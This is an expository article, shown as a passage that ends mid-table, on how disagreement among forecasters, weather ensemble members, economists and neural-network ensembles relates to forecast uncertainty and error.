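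Whether multiplying odds works also depends on what the probabilities are about. Suppose two people have each watched a separate set of 100 tosses of a bent coin and seen 60 heads. Both will put the chance of heads on the next toss at roughly 60%. Together they have seen 120 heads in 200 tosses, so they should stay there, but multiplying their odds would give 69%. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) explains that each person should instead assign a probability to every possible bias of the coin. Multiplying those probabilities adds one person's evidence to the other's, so the combined estimate stays near 60% but they can be more confident in it. The paper also shows that lay people can sometimes use this method to resolve a disagreement between experts.

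### Second opinions in practice

Forecasting tournaments show that forecasters have separate evidence often enough to matter. Starting in 2011, the Good Judgment Project competed in a tournament sponsored by US intelligence, collecting probabilities for world events from thousands of volunteers. Its averaged forecasts became more accurate when researchers *extremised* them, or pushed them closer to 0 or 1. A common method is to raise the odds to a power. With a power of 2, an average forecast of 70% becomes 84%.

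In 2014, Jonathan Baron and colleagues gave two reasons why the average of a group's forecasts tends to be too close to 50%. First, each forecaster knows only part of what the group knows and stays closer to 50% to allow for the rest, so the average is more cautious than the group's combined knowledge warrants. Second, errors near the ends of the scale mostly pull the average towards the middle, because a forecaster who should say 97% can be too high by at most three points but too low by many more.

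Extremising connects two of the rules above. Raising the geometric mean of *n* forecasters' odds to the power 1 leaves it unchanged, and raising it to the power *n* gives the product of the odds. The best power is therefore a rough estimate of how many forecasters' worth of separate evidence the group has, provided that 50% is a sensible starting point. Forecasters who have already shared their information need less extremising, so a power that improves the combined forecast of strangers can make a close-knit team's forecast overconfident.

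People can also get a second opinion from themselves. In 2008, Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked 428 people questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, then asked them without warning to guess again, either immediately or three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess. The gain was about a tenth of what they would have got from averaging with someone else's guess when the second guess was immediate, and about a third when it came three weeks later. People had probably forgotten much of their earlier reasoning by then, so they were less likely to repeat the same mistake. Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig found in 2009 that a second guess also helps more if people first assume the original was wrong and think of reasons why.

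In experiments, people tend to make too little use of other people's answers. Olivier Morin and colleagues reviewed studies of five kinds of task and found 45 in which participants gave others' answers too little weight and four in which they gave them too much. Most people would therefore become more accurate by moving further toward others' answers than they do now, whichever philosophical view is correct.

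### The argument over modesty

In the autumn of 2017, two writers took opposite sides on how far a predictor should defer to peers. Lewis, a researcher on biological risks, argued that your own conviction should count for no more than any one peer's, and for much less than an expert's. In his example, Adam gives an 80% chance that a tree is an oak and his peer Beatrice gives 40%. Oliver, an outsider who knows nothing about trees but knows that Adam and Beatrice are peers, would say 60%. Over 10,000 trees, Oliver would make smaller errors than someone who always favoured Adam or always favoured Beatrice, so Adam and Beatrice should copy him. If Adam then raised the 60% because he found the shape of the leaves convincing, he would be counting the leaves twice, since they are already the reason he said 80%.

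This is a good argument for giving both opinions equal weight, though not for averaging in particular. Lewis acknowledges in a footnote that averaging isn't quite the right rule.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, replied to modesty of this kind in a book published that November. He objected that modest people discard evidence about themselves. Someone who has practised forecasting and checking the results should take that into account, instead of reasoning that every crank also believes in his own methods. He says the crank argument would also imply that there is about a one-in-three chance you are asleep now, since dreamers usually think they are awake too. Someone who is awake has evidence that a dreamer lacks, even if the dreamer can't tell the difference.

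He also asked why modest people don't believe in God when most of the world does. Lewis puts the probability that God exists at 10%. He discounts the majority because its members did not form the belief independently, and notes that better-informed people tend to be atheists. But philosophers of religion are mostly theists, and he discounts them too, because religious people are more likely to enter the field. Choosing whom to defer to therefore takes considerable judgment about the question itself. Lewis gives the example of the early 1940s, when explosives experts would have said that bombs many orders of magnitude more powerful than existing ones were impossible, and physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said the opposite. The essay *How modest should you be* concludes that the arguments on a question should sometimes affect your credence, even if only by affecting whom you choose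 as peers and experts.

Yudkowsky defers to some people. He once spent about two months writing a lesson on sunk costs, although his colleague Anna Salamon had advised him to improvise one and see what happened. The lesson failed. He had listened to her objections and decided that he was the better judge. The failure taught him that in such cases he wasn't, and he became slower to disagree with her. At the time, his public record as a teacher of the subject was more impressive than hers, so a rule of trusting the person with the better credentials would have wrongly favoured him.

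Much of the remaining dispute is about facts, mainly how often an outsider can tell that the experts are wrong. Yudkowsky thinks a careful person can do this fairly often. Lewis replies that even people known for being right against the consensus seem to be right more often than chance but less than half the time. Both rely on impressions, and neither offers a scored list of predictions. Each says he hasn't seen the other's approach do better.

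Lewis also warns that his advice can lead people to double-count opinions. Suppose Beatrice hears Adam's 80% and revises her 40% to 60%, but Adam doesn't change his. Charlie, whose own view is 40%, then hears 80% and 60% and averages all three numbers, which gives 60%. Averaging their original opinions would have given 53%, but Charlie has counted Adam's one and a half times. To avoid this, Lewis suggests that people keep two numbers, their credence "by my lights" and their credence "all things considered". Beatrice would then act on 60% but tell Charlie 40%.

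## The record of weather ensembles and panels of economists

Lewis and Yudkowsky argued about how much weight other people's judgments deserve, but neither had a scored list of predictions. Weather services and surveys of economists have published long series of forecasts together with their spread, so anyone can check whether the average forecast misses by more when the spread is wide. In weather forecasting it usually does, because forecasters have spent decades making the spread match their errors. The link is much weaker in economics and changes from one period to another.

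### Making a weather ensemble

A weather model calculates tomorrow's atmosphere from an estimate of today's. The atmosphere is chaotic, so a tiny error in that estimate can greatly change the forecast for a week ahead. Richardson (2024), in *Evaluating the consistency of ensemble forecasts*, gives this as the reason weather centres run ensembles from slightly altered starting conditions.

Forecasters look for small changes to the starting conditions that will grow. Purely random changes would not work well, because many of them hardly grow. In breeding, forecasters run the model with and without a small change, shrink the resulting difference back to the original size and repeat until mainly the fast-growing changes remain. The singular vector method, which ECMWF uses, directly calculates which small changes will grow fastest over a set period. Some centres also add random noise to the model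 as it runs. Brenowitz, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Probabilistic Benchmark for AI Weather Models*, point out that weather centres have tuned their ensembles continuously over decades and that there is no uniform method.

Bigger disturbances produce a bigger spread, so somebody has to decide how big they should be.

### Matching the spread to the error

In an ideal ensemble, nobody could tell the real weather from one of the members. *FourCastNet 3* (2025), which presents a machine-learned weather model, uses this idea to work out how large the spread should be. Suppose the members and the real temperature are all independent draws from one distribution with variance *V*. The real temperature differs from the centre of the distribution with variance *V*, and the average of *N* members differs from it with variance *V*/*N*. Therefore:

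expected squared error of the average = *V* + *V*/*N*

With 50 members, the expected squared error of the ensemble average is 1.02*V*, so the average should typically miss by almost exactly the spread. A single member has an expected squared error of 2*V*, so it typically misses by about 1.4 times as much as the average of a large ensemble.

This is consistent with the earlier finding that spread can't reveal shared error. In the notation used there, the expected squared error of the average is *C* + *V*/*n*, where *C* is the variance of the shared error. The distance of the real weather from the centre of the distribution is an error that all the members share, so *C* equals *V* in a perfect ensemble. Forecasters produce this equality, which probability theory doesn't guarantee, by adjusting the disturbances until the spread is as large as past errors.

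To check whether an ensemble's spread matches its error, forecasters calculate a *spread-error ratio*, also known as the spread-skill ratio. As *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) describes, they average the ensemble's variance over many places and dates, divide it by the mean squared error of the ensemble's average (after a small correction for the number of members), and take the square root. If the spread is typically 2 degrees and the average typically misses by 2.5, the ratio is about 0.8. A ratio below 1 means the members agree too closely, and a ratio above 1 means they differ too much, provided the forecasts have little overall bias.

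An ensemble can have a ratio of 1 and still be unreliable. Suppose the right spread is 1 degree on half of all days and 3 degrees on the other half. The average variance is then 5, so an ensemble with a spread of 2.24 degrees every day would have a ratio of 1, although its spread would never show which days were harder to predict. *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (2025) proves more generally that equality of spread and error is necessary but not sufficient for reliability, and shows that two other standard tests can wrongly pass the same ensembles. It criticises weather centres for relying heavily on these measures.

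### Why a perfect ensemble can have a low correlation

Another test is whether days with a wide spread also have large errors. But Whitaker and Loughe (1998), in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill*, point out that the correlation between spread and error need not be high even for a perfect ensemble.

A spread of 3 degrees describes the width of a distribution and doesn't predict that the average will miss by 3 degrees. The actual temperature is a single draw from that distribution and may well land near the middle. If errors follow a normal distribution, the average will miss by less than 1 degree on about a quarter of the days with a spread of 3 degrees, and by more than 1 degree on about a third of the days with a spread of 1 degree.

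The highest correlation that a perfect ensemble can reach follows from the fact that a normal error has an average size of about 0.8 times its standard deviation. For a large ensemble:

correlation² = 0.64 × variance of the spread / (mean squared spread − 0.64 × squared mean spread)

The table applies this to two equally common kinds of day, calm and unsettled.

| Spread on calm and unsettled days | Correlation of spread with size of error | Chance that a calm day has the larger error |
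|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 degrees | 0 | 50% |
| 1.8 and 2.2 degrees | 0.13 | 44% |
| 1 and 3 degrees | 0.51 | 20% |
| 0.5 and 3.5 degrees | 0.62 | 9% |

The ensembles in the table are all perfect and differ only in how much the weather's predictability changes from day to day. The correlation can't exceed about 0.8, however large those changes are.

Whitaker and Loughe also conclude that the correlation between spread and error should be higher in places where the spread varies more from day to day, and that spread should be most useful when it is extreme, meaning far above or below its usual value for the place. They examined both conclusions in forecasts from the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction. A forecaster who sees an ordinary spread learns little beyond what the average past error already shows. Extreme spreads are rare, however, and the researchers discuss how much data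 it takes to establish what counts as extreme at a given location.

NOAA's *The relationship between spread and skill in the operational NCEP ensemble forecasts* describes how much spread varied in a simplified model of the atmosphere, which was run over 21 winters because the real archive was too short. In three-day forecasts, the spread varied most over the eastern Pacific and eastern Atlantic. The map marks regions where the standard deviation of the logarithm of the spread was above 0.28, a value that corresponds to typical departures of roughly 30% from the usual spread. At 0.28, the formula above gives a correlation of only about 0.34, even for a perfect ensemble.

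*Assessing the ensemble spread-error relationship* (2014) therefore replaces the plain correlation between spread and error with two questions: whether the spread varies enough to justify running an ensemble, and how close the correlation comes to its highest possible value. A correlation of 0.25 is poor if a perfect ensemble would reach 0.51, but very good if a perfect one would reach 0.26.

The paper tested these measures on forecasts of temperature in the western United States and of the flow of the Brahmaputra River. Statistical correction made the relationship between spread and error as reliable as a perfect ensemble's, but it removed some of the information in the day-to-day changes of the spread. The ensemble whose spread is always 2.24 degrees is the extreme case, since its spread is right on average but doesn't indicate how the expected error changes from day to day.

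### Scores from 2025 and 2026

ECMWF's physics-based ensemble now comes close to the ideal ratio. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) reports that the ensemble's ratio is within a few percent of 1 from the third day onward for every variable except temperature two metres above the ground. The ratio for that variable is 1.97 on the first day when the paper takes ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, as the truth. Short-range ratios differ if ECMWF's own estimate of the weather is taken as the truth instead, so part of an apparent mismatch in the first days can come from the choice of reference data.

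Early machine-learned weather models produced forecasts with too little spread. Engineers trained many of them to minimise squared error, and the forecast that does this is the average of all the possible outcomes. A model trained this way learns to leave out any detail it can't predict, so its forecasts are smooth and resemble one another.

Brenowitz and colleagues demonstrated the effect by treating nine forecasts for the same moment, started 12 hours apart, as an ensemble. They trained a model in stages, first to predict 6 hours ahead and eventually up to three days ahead. More long-range training significantly reduced the error of a single forecast, but it reduced the error of the ensemble's average much less, and the spread fell sharply. The forecasts came to agree mainly because the training removed their differences.

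Newer models are trained with a score that rewards a suitable spread among forecasts. *AIFS ENS becomes operational* (Lang and Magnusson, 2025) describes the machine-learned ensemble that ECMWF now runs beside its physics-based one. In training, the model produces two forecasts from different random noise. The score penalises their distance from the real weather but rewards their distance from each other, so making them identical does not improve the score. The machine-learned ensemble beats the physics-based one by up to 25% on some measures.

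The spread of AIFS ENS was too wide, exceeding the error of the ensemble average for a range of upper-air variables. ECMWF's *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues* shows this for temperature at a height of about 1.5 kilometres between the second and eighth days. Lang and Magnusson suspect that the problem comes from the ensemble's starting disturbances, which it shares with the physics-based ensemble, whose errors are larger. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* puts the errors of the machine-learned forecasts 5 to 15% below those of the physics-based ones. If an ensemble with a spread-to-error ratio of 1 cut its errors by 10% and kept the same spread, the ratio would rise to 1.11. These findings concern the first version of AIFS ENS, which ECMWF replaced on 12 May 2026 (ECMWF, 2026).

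Something similar seems to have happened with tropical cyclones. ECMWF's *Newsletter #187* reports the smallest error so far in predicting a cyclone's position three days ahead, and notes that the ensemble's predicted positions had gone from too close together to too far apart. A spread that matches the errors of one version of a model can be too wide for a more accurate version, so forecasters have to keep checking it.

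Other machine-learned ensembles come very near the ideal. *Sonny-ENS* (2026) reports an average ratio of 0.99 for forecasts one to ten days ahead, in both 2020 and 2022. The end-to-end system in the August paper, which makes forecasts from observations, averages 0.96 or 0.97 for most variables and 0.92 for temperature near the ground. But its ratios are only 0.43 to 0.68 at the very start, when it estimates the present weather. Its members differ far too little at that point, though the spread catches up within a day.

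Even when an ensemble has good average ratios, its members can share errors on particular days. According to ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*, the members of its machine-learned ensemble differ only in their starting disturbances and injected noise, so they share anything the network has learned wrongly. The members of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble also share a model. Lang and Magnusson report that this ensemble underestimated temperatures in the heatwave that struck France on 30 April 2025, even one day ahead. ECMWF was still investigating why it had done so then and in similar conditions that spring and summer.

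### Asking economists how sure they are

Some surveys of economists ask each forecaster for a whole probability distribution as well as a single number, which allows a different comparison. A forecaster might predict inflation of 2% and give a 40% chance that it will be between 2 and 2.5%, a 30% chance for the range below that, and so on. Clements, Rich and Tracy (2022), in *Surveys of Professionals*, describe the two best-known surveys of this kind. The US Survey of Professional Forecasters began at the end of 1968 and has had about 40 panellists a quarter since the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia took it over in 1990. The European Central Bank (ECB) started its survey in January 1999 and receives a little under 60 replies each time.

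The spread of the forecasters' single-number predictions is their *disagreement*, and the average width of their distributions is their *stated uncertainty*. The two add up to the variance of the pooled forecast, but they need not rise and fall together. Economists care whether they do because many researchers have used disagreement as a substitute for uncertainty, since most surveys collect only single numbers.

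The first results were encouraging. In 1987 Victor Zarnowitz and Louis Lambros reported a modest positive relationship in the US survey from 1968 to 1981. In 2003 Paolo Giordani and Paul Söderlind studied a longer period and found a relationship that was statistically significant and large enough to matter.

Later researchers questioned how Giordani and Söderlind had measured uncertainty. Giordani and Söderlind fitted a normal curve to each forecaster's distribution, which doesn't work for someone who uses only two of the ranges on the form. Boero, Smith and Wallis (2014), in *The Measurement and Characteristics of Professional Forecasters' Uncertainty*, give the example of a forecaster who puts 30% on inflation between 1.5 and 2% and 70% on the next range up. The best-fitting normal curve has no width, and the width the software reports depends on when it stops searching. When Robert Rich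 and Joseph Tracy re-examined the US survey in 2010 with other measures, they found very little relationship between disagreement and uncertainty.

### Calm and turbulent periods

Two groups of researchers have suggested opposite conditions under which disagreement is a good guide. Lahiri and Sheng, whose formula adds the variance of common shocks to disagreement, expect it to work best in stable times. In the model behind this, which Rich and Tracy (2018) explain in *A Closer Look at the Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement*, forecasters start with different opinions and then all receive the same public news. If the news is clear, everyone follows it, so uncertainty and disagreement fall together. If the news is hard to interpret, each forecaster falls back on earlier opinions, and disagreement mostly reflects how different those were. Lahiri and Sheng found some support for this in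 the US survey.

Boero and colleagues found the strongest relationship between forecasters' disagreement and the uncertainty they reported in a period that included the financial crisis. They studied the Bank of England's survey, which asks about two dozen banks, consultancies and academic institutions for forecasts one, two and three years ahead. They had found little relationship in the calm years from 1996 to 2005, but in the 27 surveys from May 2006 to November 2012 the correlations were between 0.54 and 0.81. Both measures hardly changed until the crisis began, then rose sharply together, with disagreement rising proportionally more.

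They note that the American studies fit the same pattern. The positive result of 1987 came from a period of high and unstable inflation, and the negative ones from longer periods that included the quiet decades afterwards. They conclude that disagreement is a useful proxy for uncertainty when it fluctuates widely, but that its small movements mean little. Whitaker and Loughe had reached much the same conclusion about weather ensembles.

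The two suggestions may partly concern different questions. In a stable period common shocks are small, so disagreement can be a larger share of total uncertainty, even if disagreement and total uncertainty vary too little to be highly correlated. Still, the ECB survey gives little support to either suggestion.

Rich, Song and Tracy (2012), in *The Measurement and Behavior of Uncertainty*, analysed that survey from 1999 to 2011. They looked at inflation and economic growth over two forecast horizons and measured spread in two ways, which makes eight comparisons. Disagreement never explained more than about 20% of the variation in stated uncertainty, and usually explained 10% or less. When they left out data after mid-2007, six of the eight correlations were negative, meaning that when forecasters disagreed more than usual, they were, if anything, slightly more certain.

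| Survey and period | Correlations for inflation | Correlations for growth |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England, 2006 to 2012 | 0.62 to 0.77 | 0.54 to 0.81 |
| ECB, 1999 to 2011 | 0.14 to 0.46 | 0.13 to 0.35 |
| ECB, 1999 to mid-2007 | −0.53 to −0.15 | −0.10 to 0.24 |

The crisis also raised the correlations in the ECB survey, but by less, partly because disagreement and stated uncertainty diverged again afterwards. Binder, McElroy and Sheng show in *Term Structure of Uncertainty* that disagreement spiked during the recession and then fell back, whereas stated uncertainty rose and stayed high. The Bank of England's series is shorter, so the moment when both rose sharply has more weight in it. Clements and colleagues note that this moment largely produced the series' high correlations.

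Rich and Tracy extended the analysis to 2017 and followed individual forecasters. They found no relationship large enough to matter between how far a person's forecast was from everyone else's and how uncertain that person was, either from 1999 to 2007 or in the more volatile period from 2010 to 2017.

The reason may be that some forecasters habitually give wide ranges and others narrow ones, whatever is happening in the economy. In Rich and Tracy's data, stated uncertainty depended mostly on who was answering, while disagreement depended much more on when the survey was taken. They divided the panel into four equal groups by how uncertain each member was about growth. Depending on the group, 46% to 75% of members were still in it at the next survey. When they grouped members by distance from the other forecasts instead, only 24% to 38% stayed in the same group, compared with the 25% expected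 by chance.

### How good is the stated uncertainty?

All these studies compare disagreement with the uncertainty forecasters report, whereas weather services compare spread with actual errors. A weak relationship between disagreement and reported uncertainty would matter less if forecasters were poor judges of their own uncertainty, and there is reason to think they often are.

In the last quarter of 2008, the ECB's panel expected the euro area's economy to grow by 1.2% over the next year, but it shrank by 5.5%. Binder and colleagues calculate that the average variance of the forecasters' distributions was 0.3, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.55 percentage points. The actual error was 12 times as large. The forecasters' stated uncertainty rose only once the recession was well under way, and it remained high after their errors had shrunk.

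Rich and colleagues also compared stated uncertainty with the size of later errors and found essentially no relationship. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because stated uncertainty was fairly stable before 2007, and even a perfect weather ensemble can have a low correlation between spread and error when its spread varies little. If stated uncertainty had been exactly right but had varied by only 10% either way, as in the second row of the table of weather spreads, it would have explained less than 2% of the variation in the errors. A few dozen quarterly surveys are too few to distinguish that from no relationship.

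It is easier to check whether forecasters' distributions are too wide or too narrow on average. Clements and colleagues report that forecasters in the US survey tend to be too cautious about periods up to a year ahead and too confident about the following year. The inflation forecasts of four central banks, including the Bank of England and Sweden's Riksbank, show a similar pattern.

The survey forms also affect the measurements. In early 2009, the lowest range that the ECB offered for growth was "−1% or less", and the panel put more than 60% of its probability there. Forecasters could not show how far below −1% they thought growth might fall, so their distributions looked misleadingly narrow while their point forecasts were moving sharply apart. Rich and colleagues had to leave that survey out of their growth comparison. They also dropped one inflation survey from some of their calculations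 because one panellist forecast −1% when everyone else forecast between 1.25 and 2.5%.

The US survey has changed the width of its ranges several times. For inflation, they were 2 percentage points wide for most of the 1980s, 1 point wide from 1992 and half a point wide from 2014. If a confident forecaster always puts all the probability in one range, and researchers assume it is spread evenly within that range, they will calculate an uncertainty of 0.58 points in the 1980s, 0.29 in the 1990s and 0.14 today, though the forecaster has not changed. Knüppel and Pavlova (2026), in *Survey design and professional forecasters*, warn that structural breaks in the US data complicate any assessment of how uncertainty has changed over time.

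### The years since 2020

Forecasters also erred together during the pandemic. The Chicago Fed's *Forecasting Inflation During the Pandemic* (2025) finds that households, professional forecasters and Federal Reserve policymakers all made large errors between 2020 and 2024. The rise in US inflation that began in 2021 was the biggest in 40 years and surprised most observers. Del Negro (2024) reports that professional forecasters' errors for both growth and inflation were much larger than before the pandemic.

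The survey forms changed again in these years, which weakens what should be a good test of whether disagreement rises with uncertainty. Clements and colleagues report that, from the second quarter of 2020, the US and ECB surveys altered some of their ranges and made the outer ones much wider than those in the middle. More recently, disagreement and uncertainty seem to have moved in opposite directions. The Banque de France, analysing the ECB survey up to the last quarter of 2025, found "less disagreement but heightened uncertainty". Someone who had only the forecasters' single numbers would probably have concluded that the outlook was becoming clearer.

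### Why weather spread is the better guide

A weather centre can correct its ensemble's spread. It compares the forecasts with the outcome every day, all over the world, and if the members agree too closely, it can enlarge the disturbances or add more noise. Nobody can instruct a panel of economists to disagree more, and there is also less data for checking their spread. The ECB survey had produced only 75 rounds by the time Rich and Tracy's data ended, and because each round's forecasts are for a year or more ahead, one surprise affects several rounds.

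Economists also share much of their data and many of their models, and they all face the same economic shocks. Wang (2021) notes in *How Do Agents Form Inflation Expectations?* that in the standard economic model of fully informed, rational forecasters, disagreement is zero however uncertain the future is. Real forecasters do disagree, but they can still all err in the same direction. In the Bank of England's survey of August 2010, the highest forecast for inflation a year later was 4.0%. Inflation turned out to be 4.7%, so every forecast was too low and the highest was the closest.

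The differences that remain can have little to do with the present outlook. Clements and colleagues list several reasons why forecasters disagree, including that some have better information, that they interpret the same news differently, and that they differ in which kinds of error they most want to avoid. Temperament seems to matter too. Boero and colleagues found that some forecasters were persistently optimistic, with lower inflation forecasts and higher growth forecasts than the others. If the gap between an optimist and a pessimist appears in every survey, it doesn't indicate that this year is unusually hard to predict, though a change in the gap might.

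Forecasters may also have reasons to publish forecasts that differ from what they believe. Someone who alone predicts a recession will be famous if it comes, which gives forecasters a reason to stand out and widens the spread. But someone who misses a recession along with everyone else will attract little blame, which encourages them to stay close to the others and narrows it. If every forecaster moved halfway towards the panel's average before publishing, the spread would halve, but the average and its error would stay the same. Clements and colleagues think anonymity may discourage such behaviour in the US and ECB surveys, so it is probably a bigger problem when forecasters publish under their own names.

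People who rely on economic forecasts can look at past errors, as weather services do. Clements and colleagues describe a test of this approach on the US survey. The test compared the forecasters' own distributions for inflation and growth with simple ones whose width depended only on the size of the survey's earlier errors, not on whether the current quarter seemed calm or turbulent. The forecasters' distributions were generally no more informative than the simple ones.

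## Experiments with ensembles of trained models

Engineers can build an ensemble of neural networks to order, unlike a panel of economists, and test it on questions with known answers. They usually use the deep ensemble described in the first section, which consists of copies of one network that differ only by chance. In experiments, disagreement among the copies has been a fair guide to which cases are difficult when those cases resemble the training data, but a much less dependable sign that new cases no longer resemble it.

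### Building a deep ensemble

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights and repeatedly changes them slightly to reduce the network's error on small batches of examples. An engineer builds a deep ensemble by repeating this process with different random numbers and keeping every trained network. For each new input, the average of the networks' predictions is the ensemble's prediction, and their spread is its estimate of epistemic uncertainty. An ensemble of five takes about five times as much computation to train and run as a single network.

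Members of an ensemble differ because many combinations of weights fit the same data. Researchers often picture a network's error as the height of a landscape. Training moves the network downhill, and different starting points can lead to different valleys. Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, compared networks from the same valley with networks trained from different random starts. With one common type of network, pairs from the same valley gave the same wrong answer on 19.7% of test photographs, while pairs from different starts did so on 10.5%. Majority votes were right 71% of the time in ensembles from one valley and 77% in ensembles from different starts.

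*Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) traces the idea of combining networks to Hansen and Salamon, who showed in 1990 that committees of networks outperform their individual members. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues adapted the idea to modern networks in 2017 as a simple way to measure uncertainty. In 2019 Ovadia and colleagues tested such ensembles under *distribution shift*, where the cases a model is used on differ from those it was trained on. Some of their tests used corrupted photographs. The ensembles did comparatively well, but their uncertainty estimates still got worse as the corruption increased.

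These tests made deep ensembles the standard for judging other methods. But *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) notes that their apparent advantage narrows when the members are calibrated. McAfee and Barnes give one reason. If calibrated members are right 80% of the time and averaging their predictions raises accuracy to 85%, the ensemble's average confidence is still at most 80%. The ensemble is then underconfident, like the averaged forecasts of the Good Judgment Project, and engineers can correct it the same way, by extremising its probabilities.

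### Difficult cases and unfamiliar cases

People use disagreement to identify ordinary cases that a model is likely to get wrong and to detect cases unlike anything in its training. These tasks differ because a familiar case may be difficult, such as a blurred photograph of a cat, and an unfamiliar one may be easy, such as a sharp photograph of a cat from a new kind of camera.

Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, show that a perfect score for detecting unfamiliar inputs would generally be wrong for deciding which predictions to withhold, and vice versa. The best score for detecting unfamiliar inputs compares how common an input is among unfamiliar cases with how common it is among familiar ones, and doesn't depend on the model's errors. The best score for deciding which predictions to withhold is the expected error on each input, whether that error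 comes from chance or ignorance. When they compared fourteen methods of measuring uncertainty, some that ranked at the top on one test ranked at the bottom on another.

### Ranking errors on familiar cases

Engineers increasingly replace slow physical simulations with networks that imitate them. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) built one that predicts how a sheet of material bends and thins as a press shapes it (*A finite-element-inspired bipartite graph learned simulator for manufacturability assessment*). For a corner-shaped part, the network takes 1.3 seconds and the simulation takes 480. They trained three copies of the network for each of two shapes and tested them on 25 pressings per shape. They compared the spread of the three predictions with the error of their average at every point on the sheet.

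Zhao and colleagues measured how well disagreement matched error with a rank correlation, which is 1 if ranking the points by disagreement gives the same order as ranking them by error, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. For the position of the sheet, the correlation was 0.41 for a dome and 0.73 for a corner. For thinning, it was 0.53 for the dome and 0.39 for the corner. An engineer could therefore use disagreement to decide which parts of a design to check with the slow simulation. The researchers treat disagreement as a rough indication of uncertainty, not a calibrated margin of error.

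Tangsali and colleagues obtained a similar correlation, about 0.55, with five networks that predict air pressure and friction over the surface of a car, but the spread was far too small. A range of about two standard deviations either side of the average should contain the right answer 95% of the time, but it did so only 68% of the time. Multiplying the spreads by factors of about 3, which the researchers calculated from 100 other cars, corrected this. A spread can thus rank errors usefully while greatly understating their size. The spread of only five predictions is also typically off by about a third, even under ideal conditions.

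One rival method ranked the car errors better than disagreement did, with a correlation of about 0.73. It estimates what a network doesn't know and also learns the typical size of the network's remaining errors. Disagreement, as before, leaves out the error that the ensemble's members share.

*Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (Bernardino and Aparicio, 2026) examines this weakness through a hypothetical case in which reviewers can check only 10% of the videos that a set of deepfake detectors has labelled as real or fake. The reviewers could start with the videos on which the detectors disagree most, or with those for which the average forecast is least certain. As shown earlier, the entropy of the average forecast is the detectors' average individual uncertainty plus their disagreement, so ranking by disagreement alone leaves out the individual uncertainty.

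Suppose three detectors all give a video a 50% chance of being fake. They agree completely, but their label is no better than a coin toss. For another video, they give 70%, 90% and 99%. All three think this one is fake, and their average is 86%. Someone ranking videos by disagreement would check the second video first, although the label on the first is much more likely to be wrong.

The researchers tested the two rankings on simulated detector scores. Each score combined the right answer with an error that all detectors shared and an individual error. For some videos, the individual errors were up to six times as large as usual. In all 40 combinations of settings, ranking by disagreement found fewer of the wrong labels than the other ranking, by 13 to 65 percentage points. Where the individual errors varied most, the gap grew from 13 points with 3 detectors to 57 with 50. Averaging 50 detectors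 removes most of the individual errors, so the remaining wrong labels come mainly from the shared error, which disagreement can't reveal.

The simulation is a good argument against using disagreement alone to rank errors. It is weaker evidence about detecting unfamiliar cases, because the unusual videos made each detector noisier but never made all of them confident and wrong, which is what people most fear from unfamiliar inputs. The next experiment comes closer to that situation.

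### Detecting a changed climate, a new car and a foreign image

McAfee and Barnes tested whether disagreement among networks would reveal that El Niño forecasts had become less reliable in a warmer climate. They used a climate model's simulations of 1850 to 2100, which let them check forecasts for future years. Each network received three months of data on sea temperature, ocean heat and wind, and gave probabilities for four conditions, ranging from La Niña (the cool phase) to El Niño, in each of the next 24 months.

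One experiment used three ensembles of 100 networks. The first was trained on the years 1850 to 1949, the second on 1850 to 2024, and the third on nearly the whole period. In the test simulations, the forecasts of all three got worse during the twenty-first century, and from about 2040 the members' disagreement rose along with their errors. Disagreement and errors both rose more in the first two ensembles, which were not trained on the later climate.

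The uncertainty that individual networks reported was a poor guide to this change. For forecasts more than about ten months ahead, the average network became slightly more confident as its forecasts got worse. Comparing several networks would have given warning of a problem that someone relying on one network's stated confidence could have missed. This is the best evidence here that disagreement can provide information that the members' own uncertainty estimates lack.

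Disagreement was still an imprecise warning. It rose by similar amounts whatever the starting conditions, although forecasts that started from La Niña deteriorated most. McAfee and Barnes conclude that disagreement, which measures the gain from averaging, can indicate a harmful change in the inputs but isn't designed to predict the size of the resulting errors.

The car experiment shows how much detection depends on the size of the change. Tangsali and colleagues trained their networks only on fastbacks, cars whose roof slopes down to the tail, and then tested them on two other body styles. The networks disagreed more on a randomly chosen notchback than on a randomly chosen fastback 56% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. For estate cars, which have a much blunter rear, the figure was 88%. Pressure errors were 35% larger on estates than on fastbacks, but disagreement was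 only 11% larger.

Within each car, disagreement among the models located the errors equally well for all three body styles, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.56. Engineers could therefore use disagreement to find where the ensemble's notchback predictions were weakest, but not to recognize that a notchback was unlike the training data.

### Cheap ensembles whose members barely differ

Full ensembles take a lot of computing resources, so engineers have invented designs that need less. In *BatchEnsemble*, all members share one large grid of weights, and each member has only its own multipliers for the rows and columns. For a layer with a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, five separate networks need 5 million weights, while a five-member BatchEnsemble needs 1.01 million. *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) describes other designs that use fixed masks to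 make members differ or pack several members into one network.

In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) compared BatchEnsemble with a full deep ensemble. They trained both on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested them on similar photographs, badly corrupted ones, and pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of the training categories.

| Measure | Single network | Deep ensemble | BatchEnsemble |
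|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement on familiar photographs | None | 0.037 | 0.002 |
| Disagreement on corrupted photographs | None | 0.176 | 0.008 |
| Disagreement on house numbers | None | 0.277 | 0.010 |
| Accuracy on corrupted photographs | 56% | 58% | 55% |
| Average gap between confidence and accuracy on corrupted photographs | 32 points | 21 points | 31 points |
| Chance of rating a house number as more uncertain than a familiar photograph | 89% | 92% | 89% |

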